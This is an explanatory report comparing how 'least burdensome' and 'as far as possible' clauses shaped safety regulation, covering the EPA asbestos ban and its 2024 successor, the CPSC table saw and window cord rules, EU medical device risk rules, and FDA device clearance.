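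The EPA had compared only two situations, one with no further regulation and one with no asbestos manufacturing. It had considered warning labels, stricter workplace rules and leaving the problem to other agencies, but had not calculated how many lives each would save or what each would cost. It had also studied five versions of the ban, which differed only in their dates. It reasoned that no level of exposure was free of risk, so anything short of a ban would leave some people in danger. The judges answered that Congress had not asked for zero risk. They said the EPA should have started with the least burdensome option, worked out its costs and benefits, and moved to a more burdensome one only if the first was inadequate.

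The EPA also doubted that lighter rules would work, partly because building contractors seldom followed the existing workplace limits. The judges rejected this as a reason for a ban. In their view, an agency must assume that the government will make reasonable efforts to enforce its rules, and if enforcement is poor, the government should improve it. This is one of the more questionable parts of the decision, since a workplace limit doesn't protect anybody if contractors ignore it.

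The judges treated the seven kinds of requirement as a ranking from most to least burdensome. The list does not quite follow that order, because buying back a product, which comes last, can easily cost a company more than labeling it. The ranking also gave the EPA a very large task, because the agency had to assess a series of options for each use of a substance that might have dozens.

### The cost per life saved

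Even on the figures most favourable to the EPA, the judges found some of the bans extremely expensive for what they achieved:

| Banned product | Lives saved | Cost | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shingles | 0.32 | $23m to $34m | $72m to $106m |
| Cement pipe | 3 | $128m to $227m | $43m to $76m |
| Coatings | 3.33 | $46m to $181m | $14m to $54m |
| Paper products | 0.60 | $4m to $5m | $7m to $8m |
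| Gaskets | 32 | $207m to $263m | $6m to $8m |

The judges wrote that the EPA's willingness to defend spending $23.7 million to save less than a third of a life showed that its economic review was meaningless. They noted in a footnote that swallowed toothpicks would probably kill more than a dozen Americans over the same 13 years, at least twice the number of people the bans on pipe, shingles and roof coatings would save. The comparison is weak because it leaves out the cost of preventing each death, which nobody had estimated for toothpicks.

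The figures were also doubtful. The EPA had counted only lives saved over 13 years and mentioned later ones as an unquantified extra, although asbestos diseases can take decades to appear. The judges pointed out that a 20-year-old starting work would still be at risk more than 30 years after the EPA's period ended. The true cost per life saved may therefore have been lower than the table shows. This doubt counted against the EPA because it had to justify the ban, and the judges would not let it use "unquantified benefits" to justify any cost, however high.

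British workplace law would probably have required some of these measures but not others. Under the highest disproportion factor that British nuclear inspectors use, a company might have to spend about £23 million to prevent one death. The gasket ban would have cost less than that per death prevented, even after adjusting for inflation, but the pipe and shingle bans would have cost far more.

Two of the judges' other criticisms did not depend on the least burdensome requirement. The EPA had adopted a new method of estimating exposure after its hearings closed, so nobody could challenge it, and nearly 80% of the estimated benefit of banning gaskets came from this method. The agency had also refused to assess the dangers of the substitutes. It conceded that making PVC or ductile iron pipe, the likely substitutes for asbestos pipe, might cause about as many cancers as making asbestos pipe.

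Brakes and similar products accounted for nearly three-quarters of the asbestos deaths the EPA expected to prevent. An EPA-commissioned study by mechanical engineers found that substitutes might not be safe in older cars designed for asbestos brakes. One of the engineers warned that additional skidding accidents would outweigh any health benefit. For new cars, however, most manufacturers had already switched to other materials. The judges said they might have upheld that part of the ban if the EPA had properly considered less burdensome options.

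### The unused innovation clause

The judges relied on the "least burdensome" wording and on section 2(c), which requires the EPA to consider the environmental, economic and social impact of its actions. They did not cite the innovation clause.

Innovation came up mainly in the EPA's defense of its ban on some products that had no substitute yet. The agency argued that the ban would push companies to invent substitutes, and that it could grant waivers if they failed. The judges agreed that a ban "can lead to great innovation" and that regulators may require technology that does not exist yet. But they held that the EPA needed a stronger case for banning products without substitutes, and could not rely on waivers because companies would have to prove that they deserved them.

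In the best-known case under this Act, a specific limit on the regulator's choice of measure helped defeat the rule, while the general policy on innovation played no visible part in the outcome. That policy is still in force in its original words, according to the amendment notes to the U.S. Code's *Findings, policy, and intent* (2019).

### From 1991 to the new asbestos ban

The decision left the ban in place only for asbestos products that companies had stopped making by July 1989 and for uses that nobody had invented yet.

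Environmental groups immediately said the ruling proved the Act inadequate (press coverage cited in Nakayama, 1992). They were largely right, as the EPA completed no further ban on an existing chemical under section 6(a) before Congress amended the Act in 2016. The agency proposed to ban small lead fishing sinkers in 1994 but never finished the rule. Rothschild (2024) describes the law as "long considered a dead letter" after the asbestos ban failed.

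The EPA was also partly responsible for this. The judges had sent the asbestos rule back for more work and indicated which part was closest to acceptable, but the agency never produced the missing analysis. It may have concluded that calculating the costs and benefits of every less burdensome option would take too long for any chemical with many uses.

In 2016 Congress removed the least burdensome requirement from section 6(a). The EPA now decides whether a risk is unreasonable without considering cost. If the risk is unreasonable, the agency must regulate the chemical "to the extent necessary" to end it. When writing the rule, the EPA must still consider the cost-effectiveness of the rule and of at least one alternative. Congress kept the substantial evidence standard.

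The EPA used its new powers in March 2024 to ban the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that American companies still imported. Many of these uses were in chlorine plants, and a company that has to convert several plants gets up to 12 years to finish the last one. Industry groups argued in court that the ban went too far, while a steelworkers' union and public health groups argued that it did not go far enough. In June 2025, under a new administration, the EPA told the court that it would reconsider the rule, but it dropped that plan a few weeks later.

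The challenges ended up in the Fifth Circuit again. The Asbestos Disease Awareness Organization (ADAO, 2026), one of the groups that wanted a stricter rule, reported on the hearing in June 2026. It wrote that the government's lawyer said that if the EPA could not ban asbestos, "it's unclear under what circumstances EPA could ever ban a chemical".

The judges did not have to answer that. On 19 November 2026, in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2026), they dismissed all the challenges because no challenger had shown standing, meaning a concrete injury that the court could remedy. The industry groups had devoted only a couple of lines of their opening brief to standing. The ban therefore stands as written, though the judges did not decide whether it was justified. *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026) calls it the first asbestos ban under this Act to survive an appeal.

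Two months earlier, in *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA*, another panel of the same court had ruled against the EPA over a similar rule, its 2024 restrictions on the solvent methylene chloride. Bergeson (2026), in *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review*, reports that the judges found errors of law and a lack of substantial evidence, and annulled both the rule and the finding of unreasonable risk behind it. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief*, business groups had also argued that the EPA had gone further than necessary. The words "to the extent necessary" thus let companies make an argument close to the old one, that a rule was not the least burdensome option.

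Bergeson (2026) argues in *The East Fork Decision* that the EPA now needs a strong record for any action under the Act and cannot dismiss contrary information without robust justification. Bergeson's law firm advises companies on chemical regulation, but the outcome of the case supports this reading. Removing the "least burdensome" qualifier did not protect the EPA in court, because the standard of review was still strict.

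### Table saws and the brake that stops the blade

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) faces similar limits. Since 1981 it has been able to issue a mandatory safety standard for a product only if it finds, among other things, that:

- the benefits bear a reasonable relationship to the costs;
- the rule is the least burdensome one that prevents or adequately reduces the risk; and
- any voluntary standard the industry has adopted would not adequately reduce the risk, or too few companies would follow it.

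As with the chemicals law, a court can overturn the rule if these findings lack substantial evidence.

The CPSC tried to regulate table saws, which have a circular blade that sticks up through a table. The user pushes the wood towards the blade by hand. In 1999 an inventor, Steve Gass, developed a system that passes a small electrical signal through the blade. Skin conducts electricity better than dry wood, so when a finger touches the blade the signal changes, and a brake stops the blade and drops it below the table. The user usually gets a small cut instead of losing a finger. Gass and his partners founded the company SawStop, and in 2003 they petitioned the CPSC to require table saws to provide this kind of protection.

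Using data from 2007 and 2008, the CPSC estimated that table saw blades caused about 67,300 medically treated injuries a year, including 11 amputations a day, and that these injuries cost $2.36 billion a year. The proposed rule, *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2017), gave a narrower count of 30,800 injuries treated in emergency departments in 2015.

The CPSC voted unanimously in 2011 to begin the rulemaking, but did not vote to publish a proposal until 2017, when the vote was 3 to 2. The proposed rule required a saw to limit the cut to 3.5 mm when a probe representing a finger approached the blade at one metre per second. Because this was a performance standard, manufacturers could use any technology that passed the test. In a supplementary proposal of the same title (2023), the CPSC estimated that the rule would bring net benefits of about $1.28 billion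 to $2.32 billion a year, after costs to manufacturers and buyers. The rule would have prevented or reduced more than 49,000 treated injuries a year, according to ENR's *Trump Administration Drops Planned Consumer Table Saw Safety Rule*.

Manufacturers opposed the proposed rule. In *Facts About CPSC’s Proposed Table Saw Rule*, their trade association, the Power Tool Institute, argues that the price of saws would more than double and that some companies might stop making them. Cheap portable saws would be affected most, because the brake adds about as much to the cost of a small saw as a large one.

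### Patents and voluntary standards

SawStop's patents made it harder to argue that the rule was the least burdensome. Manufacturers feared that in practice they would all have to buy a licence from the company that had asked for the rule. When Bosch introduced its own system, SawStop complained to the US International Trade Commission, which barred Bosch's saw from import in January 2017 for infringing SawStop's patents. That July, the patents passed to Tooltechnic Systems, according to a CPSC document. During the 2024 hearings, SawStop offered to give up a key patent once a rule took effect. The offer addressed part of the objection, though the company held other patents.

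The industry also relied on its voluntary standard, which from 2010 required a modular blade guard that users can remove and refit. The Power Tool Institute argued that the CPSC must by law defer to such a standard if it works. The CPSC's own analysis of injuries from 2004 to 2018, cited by ENR, found no reduction in injuries between 2010 and 2018. This is fairly strong evidence against the guard, but it is not conclusive, because many people were still using older saws and the figures do not separate the effect of a poor guard from the effect of users removing a good one.

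On 20 August 2025 the CPSC announced that it would drop the proposal together with several others. The agency said these rules "no longer align with agency priorities" and fail to advance safety, according to Woodworking Network's *CPSC drops plan to require table saw safety devices*. The withdrawal took effect on 29 September 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). Consumer advocates quoted in ConsumerAffairs' *CPSC drops key safety rules on table saws, off-road vehicles* called the decision "politics and cruelty", while the acting chairman, Peter Feldman, defended it as a return to "sound science and common sense".

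No court ever reviewed the table saw rule, so nobody knows whether it would have met the least burdensome requirement. The requirement was probably not the only cause of the rule's failure, since the commissioners were divided and the leadership changed. But it made adopting the rule much harder than abandoning it. The CPSC needed detailed findings on costs, alternatives and voluntary standards that could survive a lawsuit before it could adopt the rule. After 14 years, it abandoned the rule by publishing a short notice that it no longer intended to issue a final version, without revising its estimate of the benefits.

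### The jury in Osorio

A person injured by a saw can sue the manufacturer without waiting for the CPSC to act. In 2005 Carlos Osorio was installing a wooden floor in Massachusetts when he badly injured his hand on an inexpensive Ryobi table saw. He sued the maker, One World Technologies, arguing that the saw was defective because it lacked a system like SawStop's. A federal jury awarded him $1.5 million, and the First Circuit Court of Appeals upheld the verdict in *Osorio v. One World Technologies* (2011).

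Osorio had less to prove than the CPSC. Under Massachusetts law, the jury weighed how serious and how likely the injury was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would cost and what disadvantages it would have for the user. The jury did not have to find that Osorio's proposed design was the least burdensome solution, and the industry's voluntary standard was not a complete defence. Gass testified about his invention, which Ryobi had negotiated to license years earlier without concluding a deal.

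The company objected that on Osorio's theory every saw without the technology would be defective, so a jury would in effect set a safety standard for the whole industry. It also argued that the system would make a cheap, light saw expensive and heavy. The judges replied that the jury had assessed only one model, and that balancing price and weight against safety was the jury's job.

The company's worry about regulation by jury was reasonable, because different juries can decide the same facts differently. In a similar case in Illinois, a federal jury found for Ryobi, though an appeals court ordered a new trial in 2013 because the company's lawyer had made improper arguments. Verdicts like Osorio's did not lead the industry to adopt the technology. A manufacturer may find it cheaper to pay damages in an occasional lawsuit than to redesign all its saws.

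### Window cords

In November 2022 the CPSC completed a rule on custom-made blinds and shades. Young children can strangle themselves on the cords, and the agency counted about nine deaths a year. The industry's voluntary standard had already removed accessible cords from ready-made blinds, and the rule would have applied much the same requirements to custom products.

The manufacturers' association sued, and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck the rule down in September 2023 because the CPSC had not let the public comment on the incident data it relied on, had done a flawed cost-benefit analysis, and had set an arbitrary compliance deadline of about six months. The court did not hold that a lighter rule would have been enough. The industry's own revised standard, which removed free-hanging cords from custom products but still allowed some loops, took effect in June 2024.

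### Did these clauses stop bad rules?

Defenders of these clauses have a good case in some respects. The EPA's 1989 asbestos ban might have put less safe brakes on older cars if it had taken full effect, and the agency refused to find out whether it would. The ban would also have made others spend very large sums for a few of the lives the agency expected to save. In both the asbestos and window-cord cases, the agencies relied on important data that outsiders could not examine in time. An agency that has to compare its preferred rule with lighter ones is more likely to discover such problems itself.

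The SBA Office of Advocacy, a federal office that represents small businesses, also criticized the table saw proposal. In its *Advocacy Comments on CPSC's Proposed Safety Standard for Table Saws* (2024), the office called the CPSC's analysis of the effects on small businesses deficient and asked for a new one.

But a court could have corrected most of these defects without a least burdensome requirement. The window-cord rule failed for ordinary reasons of procedure and evidence, and the methylene chloride rule failed after Congress had repealed the requirement for chemicals. In the asbestos case, the requirement added a duty to calculate the effects of every less burdensome option. That duty stopped the ban on asbestos brakes for new cars, even though the judges thought the ban looked reasonable.

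The clauses also did not require an agency to replace a failed rule with a better one. The EPA could not show that its ban was the least burdensome option, so most asbestos products stayed legal, and the next ban came 33 years later. By contrast, a British company that cannot show that a safety measure is grossly disproportionate has to adopt it.

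## Medical devices in the EU: reducing risk "as far as possible"

The American agencies that tried to ban asbestos or require safer saws had to show that no less burdensome rule would be enough. EU law on medical devices instead requires the manufacturer to justify its product before selling it. The manufacturer must reduce risks "as far as possible", and the European Commission's view is that cost does not justify stopping earlier. But a designer can nearly always think of one more safety feature, so manufacturers needed to know when they had done enough.

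### From design to CE marking

The rules cover everything from sticking plasters to pacemakers and medical apps, in four classes from I (low risk) to III (high risk). A device normally reaches the market in five steps:

1. The manufacturer works out which safety requirements apply. A 1993 directive called them "essential requirements". The Medical Devices Regulation, which took effect in 2021, has a longer list in its Annex I.
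2. It identifies and reduces the risks, usually by following ISO 14971, an international standard on risk management.
3. It gathers clinical evidence and puts everything in a technical file.
4. If the device is above class I, it hires a notified body, which audits its quality system and examines technical files, most thoroughly for class III.
5. If the notified body is satisfied, it issues a certificate. The manufacturer adds the CE marking and can sell the device throughout the EU.

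In the United States, a federal agency clears many medical devices, but in the EU public authorities do not normally approve them in advance. The EU manufacturer therefore interprets "as far as possible" first, followed by a private company that the manufacturer chooses and pays.

### The dispute over cost

ISO 14971 defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. The second edition, ISO's *Medical devices* (2007), let manufacturers decide how much risk was acceptable and disregard negligible risks. One of its annexes described reducing risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), the idea behind the British test of gross disproportion.

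In November 2010 the Commission formally objected to the standard, a month after a regular international review had confirmed it by a broad majority. CEN, the European standards body, left the standard's requirements unchanged in the 2012 European edition but rewrote the annexes that explain how far those requirements satisfy EU law. The new annexes listed seven "content deviations". Under these, manufacturers had to reduce all risks, including negligible ones, and weigh them against the device's benefit regardless of their own threshold for acceptable risk. Under the third deviation, neither manufacturers nor notified bodies could use ALARP to take cost into account, because the directive's phrase "as far as possible" left no room for economic arguments.

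This reduced the legal value of following the standard. The presumption of compliance covers only the points on which a harmonised standard matches the law, so a manufacturer that had fully complied with ISO 14971 still had to show that it had dealt with the gaps.

Notified bodies and industry associations replied in the *Consensus Paper for the Interpretation and Application of Annexes Z* (2014) from Team-NB, an association of notified bodies. They argued that a strict reading gave manufacturers no point at which they could stop reducing risk, and that the resulting devices might be too expensive for many patients, who would then not benefit from the added safety.

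They also had a textual argument, because a recital of the 1993 directive stated that references to "minimising" or "reducing" risk must take account of "technical and economical considerations", provided that patients and users remain well protected. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the directive left no room for economics. A recital cannot override a law's articles and annexes, but it can help to interpret them, and this one dealt with the words in dispute. The Commission's best reply is that the recital allows economic considerations only if protection stays high, so it does not let a company freely balance money against safety.

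### The compromise of 2014

The consensus paper accepted that a manufacturer must not trade safety off against business interests, but allowed it to choose and document an end point for risk reduction:

- The manufacturer has applied the measures in a harmonised standard for that kind of device.
- If there is none, it has followed another recognised national or international standard.
- If there is no such standard either, it has assessed the best means of reducing the risk, using past data, best medical practice and the state of the art.
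- Further measures would not make the device safer.

These end points are practical, and an auditor can check them. Cost is not one of them, but it can still influence the result, because standards writers are unlikely to require a technique that very few companies can afford.

The paper also gave manufacturers more freedom than its end points suggest. It treated a risk as acceptable from the start if death or serious deterioration of health was unlikely. It also equated "risk" in the directive with "unacceptable risk" in the standard, which largely restored the threshold that the Commission had objected to. Twelve of the working group's 18 members came from manufacturers or their trade associations. The Commission never accepted the paper, but it was still useful to manufacturers because it described how Team-NB's auditors would examine a risk file.

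### What the Regulation changed

Annex I of the European Union's Medical Devices Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), now limits how far manufacturers must reduce risk. Section 2 defines reducing risks as far as possible as reducing them as far as possible "without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio". A manufacturer may therefore leave out a safety feature that would make the device worse for patients overall. For example, thicker insulation might make a heart catheter safer electrically but too stiff to steer through an artery.

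The Regulation adopts part of each side's position. Section 8 requires manufacturers to minimise "all known and foreseeable risks", with no exception for negligible ones, as the Commission wanted. Section 4 requires them to reduce the remaining risk until it "is judged acceptable", which is close to the standard's wording. The sections on reducing risk do not mention cost, and the benefit-risk ratio compares only medical benefits and medical risks. The Regulation therefore supports the Commission on cost, which had been the most disputed point.

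It doesn't address the argument about access. If an extra feature doubles the price and some hospitals stop buying the device, the benefit-risk ratio for each patient who gets it still improves.

ISO published a third edition of the standard in 2019, without the annex on ALARP, and the EU has since listed it as a harmonised standard. Van Vroonhoven (2022) writes in *Risk management for medical devices and the new BS EN ISO 14971* that no deviations remain between the two texts. He works for Philips and was in the group that wrote the 2014 paper. He also advises manufacturers to base their end points on international standards that contain state-of-the-art solutions, so the main idea of the compromise survived.

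### How manufacturers assess the state of the art

Annex I refers to the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The 2019 standard defines the state of the art as currently and generally accepted good practice in technology and medicine, which need not be the most advanced solution. This is closer to the lowest German benchmark, the "generally accepted rules of technology", than to the level that German lawyers call the "state of the art".

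BSI's *ISO 14971:2019 Risk Management for Medical Devices* (2019) describes how a notified body applies this. (BSI here is the British standards organisation, not the German cybersecurity office.) The manufacturer compares its device with the alternatives for the same condition, including other therapies and no treatment. A device that is more hazardous than the alternatives, without a correspondingly greater benefit, may fall below the state of the art. The manufacturer has to repeat the comparison throughout the device's life, so an unchanged device can later fall below the state of the art.

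BSI rejects "economic practicability" as a reason for accepting unnecessary risk, but concedes that a device's cost may influence the available data on the state of the art. This is probably the main way cost still matters. If a technique is so expensive that few hospitals use it, there will be little data on it and few doctors will regard it as normal practice. Cost then affects what the field accepts as good practice, but a manufacturer cannot use its own budget to justify unnecessary risk.

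### A needle taken through the steps

Suppose a company sells 10 million needles a year for taking blood in hospitals. The figures in this example are invented. A nurse may prick herself on a used needle and catch an infection from the patient's blood.

The company first estimates the risk. If a nurse pricks herself once in 2,000 uses, and one prick in 500 causes an infection, the probability of infection is 1 in a million per use. That is 10 infections a year. The company then considers three designs:

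| Design | Infections a year | Extra cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Plain needle with a printed warning | 10 | None |
| Shield that the nurse clicks over the tip | 4 | €500,000 |
| Needle that retracts by itself | 1 | €3 million |

Annex I requires the company to make the design itself as safe as possible first, then add protective measures such as shields and alarms, and only then rely on warnings and training. The retracting needle is the safest design, so the company needs a good reason to reject it. It cannot skip to the warning just because a risk of 1 in a million sounds low.

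The retracting needle prevents three more infections than the shield and costs €2.5 million more, or about €833,000 per additional infection prevented. Under the British test with a disproportion factor of 3, the needle would be compulsory only if preventing an infection was worth at least €278,000. The company can't use this calculation to reject the design under Annex I.

The company can reject the retracting needle on medical grounds. If the needle sometimes retracts too early in small children, the nurse has to puncture the child again. The spring might also flick blood into the air, and the company must check that a new safety measure does not create new risks. If tests confirmed either problem, the company might be able to justify keeping the shield, perhaps only on the version for children.

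The company has two further arguments. The specific rule on needle-stick injuries requires reduction as far as possible "and appropriate", and the company might claim that the extra words allow it to consider cost. That would be risky, given the Commission's position on the older text. The safer argument is that a shield is the generally acknowledged state of the art, because the relevant standard recommends one and most hospitals use one. A notified body might well accept this today, but the argument will weaken as retracting needles spread.

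Finally, the company weighs all the remaining risks together against the benefit of the blood tests, informs users of those risks and monitors accident reports. If nurses prick themselves more often than it estimated, it has to reassess the risks.

### PIP and the limits of the audit

This system depends on the notified body noticing when the file and the product differ. In 2008 Elisabeth Schmitt had breast implants fitted in Germany. Their French manufacturer, Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), had hired the German testing company TÜV Rheinland as its notified body. In 2010 the French authorities established that PIP had been using industrial silicone that did not meet quality standards. Mrs Schmitt had the implants removed and, because PIP had become insolvent, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, according to the press release on the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15*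 (2017).

TÜV Rheinland had visited PIP eight times in about ten years, always by appointment. It had not examined the implants or the company's business records. Mrs Schmitt argued that the delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved silicone.

The 1993 directive required notified bodies to carry out "appropriate" inspections and allowed them to make unannounced visits. The Court of Justice ruled on 16 February 2017 that they had no general duty to make such visits, examine devices or check business records. However, Scottish Legal News' *Quality auditors of medical devices under no general obligation to ensure conformity* also reports that a notified body with evidence that a device may not comply must take steps to make the manufacturer comply. The Court held that notified bodies have some discretion but must act with due diligence.

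The exception has a weakness, because an auditor that never checks the invoices is unlikely to find the evidence that would oblige it to check them. In the auditors' defence, the directive made the manufacturer responsible for its products, and a fee for auditing a quality system does not pay for a fraud investigation.

As Palmer and Campbell (2017) explain in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*, the Court agreed that the notified body's role is to protect the people who receive the device, but left national courts to decide whether patients can claim damages from it. Mrs Schmitt lost in Germany's Federal Court of Justice in June 2017 because there was no evidence that TÜV Rheinland had missed a warning sign. French courts hearing other women's claims reached conflicting conclusions. *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach*, by Verbruggen and van Leeuwen,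 also considers what the Court's judgment means for private certification in EU law generally, since many other products depend on notified bodies.

The Regulation has since replaced much of this discretion with fixed duties. A notified body must audit each manufacturer's site without warning at least once every five years and test samples of the devices. PIP always knew when the auditors were coming, so an unannounced visit would have had a much better chance of exposing it.

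### Certification after 2021

The Regulation required more clinical evidence and stricter audits, for both new devices and those already on the market. It took effect on 26 May 2021, a year late because of the pandemic. Few notified bodies had met the stricter conditions for appointment by then, so manufacturers had to wait for certificates. The EU extended the deadlines for older devices to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the risk class. By December 2025 there were 51 notified bodies for medical devices.

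The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) concluded that devices had become safer under the Regulation, but at "high and often disproportionate compliance costs". Certification was slow, its length was hard to predict, and notified bodies in different countries applied the rules differently. Some devices had become less available, especially innovative ones and those for small groups of patients. The Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026) also reports supply shortages and withdrawals of critical devices.

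The evidence from stakeholders is broad but lopsided. The Commission's call for evidence in autumn 2025 drew 427 valid submissions:

| Who responded | Submissions |
|---|---|
| Companies | 199 |
| Business associations | 61 |
| Individuals | 45 |
| Non-governmental organisations | 36 |
| Academic and research institutions | 31 |
| Public authorities | 13 |
| Notified bodies | 5 |
| Consumer organisations | 1 |

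Nearly two-thirds of the companies were small or medium-sized. Most respondents agreed that the rules were costly and complex, which is good evidence of how manufacturers experience them. But anyone could respond, and 61% of respondents were companies or their associations, so the results do not measure how many devices disappeared or how much longer certification takes.

The 2014 warning that strict rules could restrict access to devices therefore seems to have come true, but for a different reason. That warning was about the duty to reduce risk without regard to cost. The Commission's findings mostly concern the cost and delay of proving compliance, through clinical data, repeated certification and queues at notified bodies.

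### The reform proposal

The Commission proposed its reform on 16 December 2025. Most of it concerns procedure and evidence, not how safe a device must be:

- Certificates would no longer expire after five years at most. Notified bodies would review devices periodically instead, according to their risk.
- They would be less involved in checking class IIa and IIb devices.
- Manufacturers could use a wider range of clinical data, and devices based on well-established technology would face lighter requirements.
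- Some products, including certain software and reusable surgical instruments, would move to a lower risk class.
- Breakthrough devices and devices for rare conditions would get faster reviews.

The Commission estimates that the measures would save more than €3 billion a year. It did not carry out a full impact assessment because it considered the measures targeted simplifications with no viable alternatives. That is a weak justification for a change of this size, though a separate evaluation and a cost-savings analysis support the proposal.

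The industry association MedTech Europe (2026) welcomed the open-ended certificates and asked for changes elsewhere. In June some member states were cautious about the combined effect of so many simplifications. On 8 December 2026 health ministers adopted the Council's position, which keeps recertification for high-risk devices, according to *MDR-Reform*, a statement by the German industry association Pharma Deutschland. Germany, France and Denmark had wanted to abolish recertification for these devices, which they estimated would save about €227 million a year. In *Medizinprodukte*, the German testing companies' association TÜV-Verband warned of safety gaps from fewer independent checks and lower safety requirements for AI. Its members sell those checks, but the PIP case makes the concern hard to dismiss.

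The European Parliament's public health committee kept most of the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that the full Parliament would vote in December, earlier than planned as of June. Parliament and the Council must then agree on a common text, so the 2017 rules still apply, with the amendments already in force. The Commission had also wanted to limit how far the AI Act applies to medical devices, but a deal in May 2026 kept them under the Act's high-risk requirements, according to MedTech Europe's *MedTech Monthly* (2026).

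### "Whilst supporting innovation"

The Regulation also has an innovation clause in its first recital, which describes the aim as a framework that ensures a high level of safety and health "whilst supporting innovation". The Regulation does not make this a duty for anyone, so a manufacturer could at most ask a court to interpret an unclear provision in light of the recital. *Schmitt* was decided two months before the Regulation was adopted and concerned the old directive, and no well-known judgment since has depended on the recital.

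The aim of supporting innovation has had more influence on legislators. The Commission quoted it when proposing the reform, and used it to argue that the Regulation was failing by its own standards.

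## Regulators told to spare innovation: the US device agency and the UK data authority

Two laws, one in the United States and one in Britain, put a binding duty on the regulator without changing the standard a company has to meet. The EU's device regulation, by contrast, mentions innovation only in a recital. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices before sale, must look for the "least burdensome" way for a manufacturer to show that its device meets the required standard. The UK's data protection regulator must consider the desirability of promoting innovation.

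### Clearance by comparison with an older device

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Class III devices, such as pacemakers and replacement heart valves, normally need premarket approval, for which the maker must submit full reports of its investigations, typically with clinical data. Most other devices that need a review go through a shorter process called 510(k) clearance. The manufacturer must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The two devices must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the new device must be as safe and effective as the predicate and raise no different questions of safety. Most companies can do this without clinical data.

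GAO's *FDA Medical Device Reviews* (2017), from the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, shows how much the FDA relies on this route. From 2001 to 2016 the agency cleared 51,028 devices and approved 506. In 2014 reviews averaged 125 days for lower-risk devices and 330 days for higher-risk ones.

In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court rejected Medtronic's argument that federal regulation barred Lora Lohr from suing it under state law. Her pacemaker had failed in 1990, three years after doctors implanted it, and she needed emergency surgery. The probable cause was a wire that the FDA had cleared as equivalent to older models. The Court noted that clearance examines equivalence rather than safety and took the agency about 20 hours on average, compared with 1,200 for an approval. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it held that approval, unlike clearance, does block most such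 claims, because the FDA has then examined the device's safety itself.

### Asking for clinical data last

Congress added the least burdensome requirement in 1997. It limits the evidence the FDA can request, whereas the similar words that defeated the asbestos ban limited the rules an agency could adopt. When the FDA asks for information to show equivalence, it may request only what is necessary and must consider the least burdensome means of showing equivalence. A parallel rule covers the clinical data it specifies for approvals. In 2012 Congress defined "necessary" as the minimum required information. In 2016 it extended the requirement to follow-up questions about approval applications, ordered training for reviewers, and required the agency to explain briefly in major decisions how it applied the requirement. Under the statute, the standards for clearance and approval stay the same.

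In FDA's *The Least Burdensome Provisions* (2019), a guidance document that is not legally binding, the agency applies the idea to everything it does with devices, including monitoring after sale. Its device chief, Jeffrey Shuren, said of the draft that the approach "goes beyond what Congress has put into the law", according to Medtech Insight's *'Least Burdensome' Supersized*. Reviewers should ask only for what they need to know, and for clearances they should work upwards through four kinds of evidence:

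1. descriptions, such as a comparison of the dimensions of two bone plates made of the same material;
2. laboratory bench tests, or analysis of patient samples;
3. animal or biocompatibility tests;
4. clinical data, if nothing else answers the question.

The FDA also accepts more uncertainty when a device's probable benefits are high or its probable risks low, and it considers whether a company can collect some of the data after the device is on sale. For some diagnostic tests it has accepted warnings on the label instead of fail-safe mechanisms in the design, whereas EU law ranks warnings last among the ways to reduce risk.

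### How the FDA applied the duty

The number of formal letters asking manufacturers for more information gives a rough measure of the burden. GAO estimated them for each year's clearance submissions:

| Year | Submissions for clearance | Letters asking for more information | Letters per 100 submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 4,229 | 2,599 | 61 |
| 2005 | 3,627 | 3,128 | 86 |
| 2010 | 3,852 | 6,692 | 174 |
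| 2012 | 3,983 | 6,193 | 155 |
| 2013 | 3,866 | 3,411 | 88 |
| 2016 | 3,389 | 2,993 | 88 |

The rate nearly tripled between 2001 and 2010, with the duty in force throughout. FDA officials credited its later fall to other reforms, such as checking that submissions were complete before accepting them and settling small questions informally. The figures cannot show how many letters the FDA would have sent without the duty, but the duty clearly did not stop reviewers from asking for much more.

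A manufacturer that objects to a request can appeal to the reviewer's superiors. Of 63 appeals against significant decisions from 2013 to 2016, 33 raised the least burdensome requirement, and the FDA agreed at least partly in 11 of those. In one case it reopened the file because some of its requests had been unwarranted, although it found the company's evidence insufficient. Industry representatives told the auditors that companies often comply with requests they think excessive because they will need the agency's goodwill for their next product. They also suspected that some reviewers made requests out of intellectual curiosity.

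The auditors mainly criticized the FDA for never measuring whether its staff followed the requirement, although it had announced plans to do so in 2002. After 1999, the agency offered no course devoted to the subject until the training that Congress ordered in 2016. Citeline's *Early Signs Positive From FDA's Least-Burdensome Training* reports that this training improved reviewers' knowledge, but that the FDA could not yet quantify its effect on reviews. The agency later let companies flag a request as not the least burdensome and gave itself 21 days to review each flag. GAO then closed its recommendation as implemented.

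Courts have had little to do with this. They also tend to defer to the FDA on the science, as a federal appeals court did in *Cytori Therapeutics v. FDA* (2013) when it upheld the agency's refusal to clear two devices for extracting cells from fat tissue.

### Are cleared devices less safe?

The FDA commissioned the best-known criticism of clearance. In July 2011 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, concluded that the 510(k) route could not reliably screen devices for safety and effectiveness. It recommended replacing the route, but the FDA kept it. The committee's argument was mainly legal. A new device has to match a predicate, which matched an earlier one, and the chain can lead back to a product sold before 1976 whose safety nobody had systematically assessed. The committee did not measure injuries, and it stressed that it was not calling the devices on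 the market unsafe.

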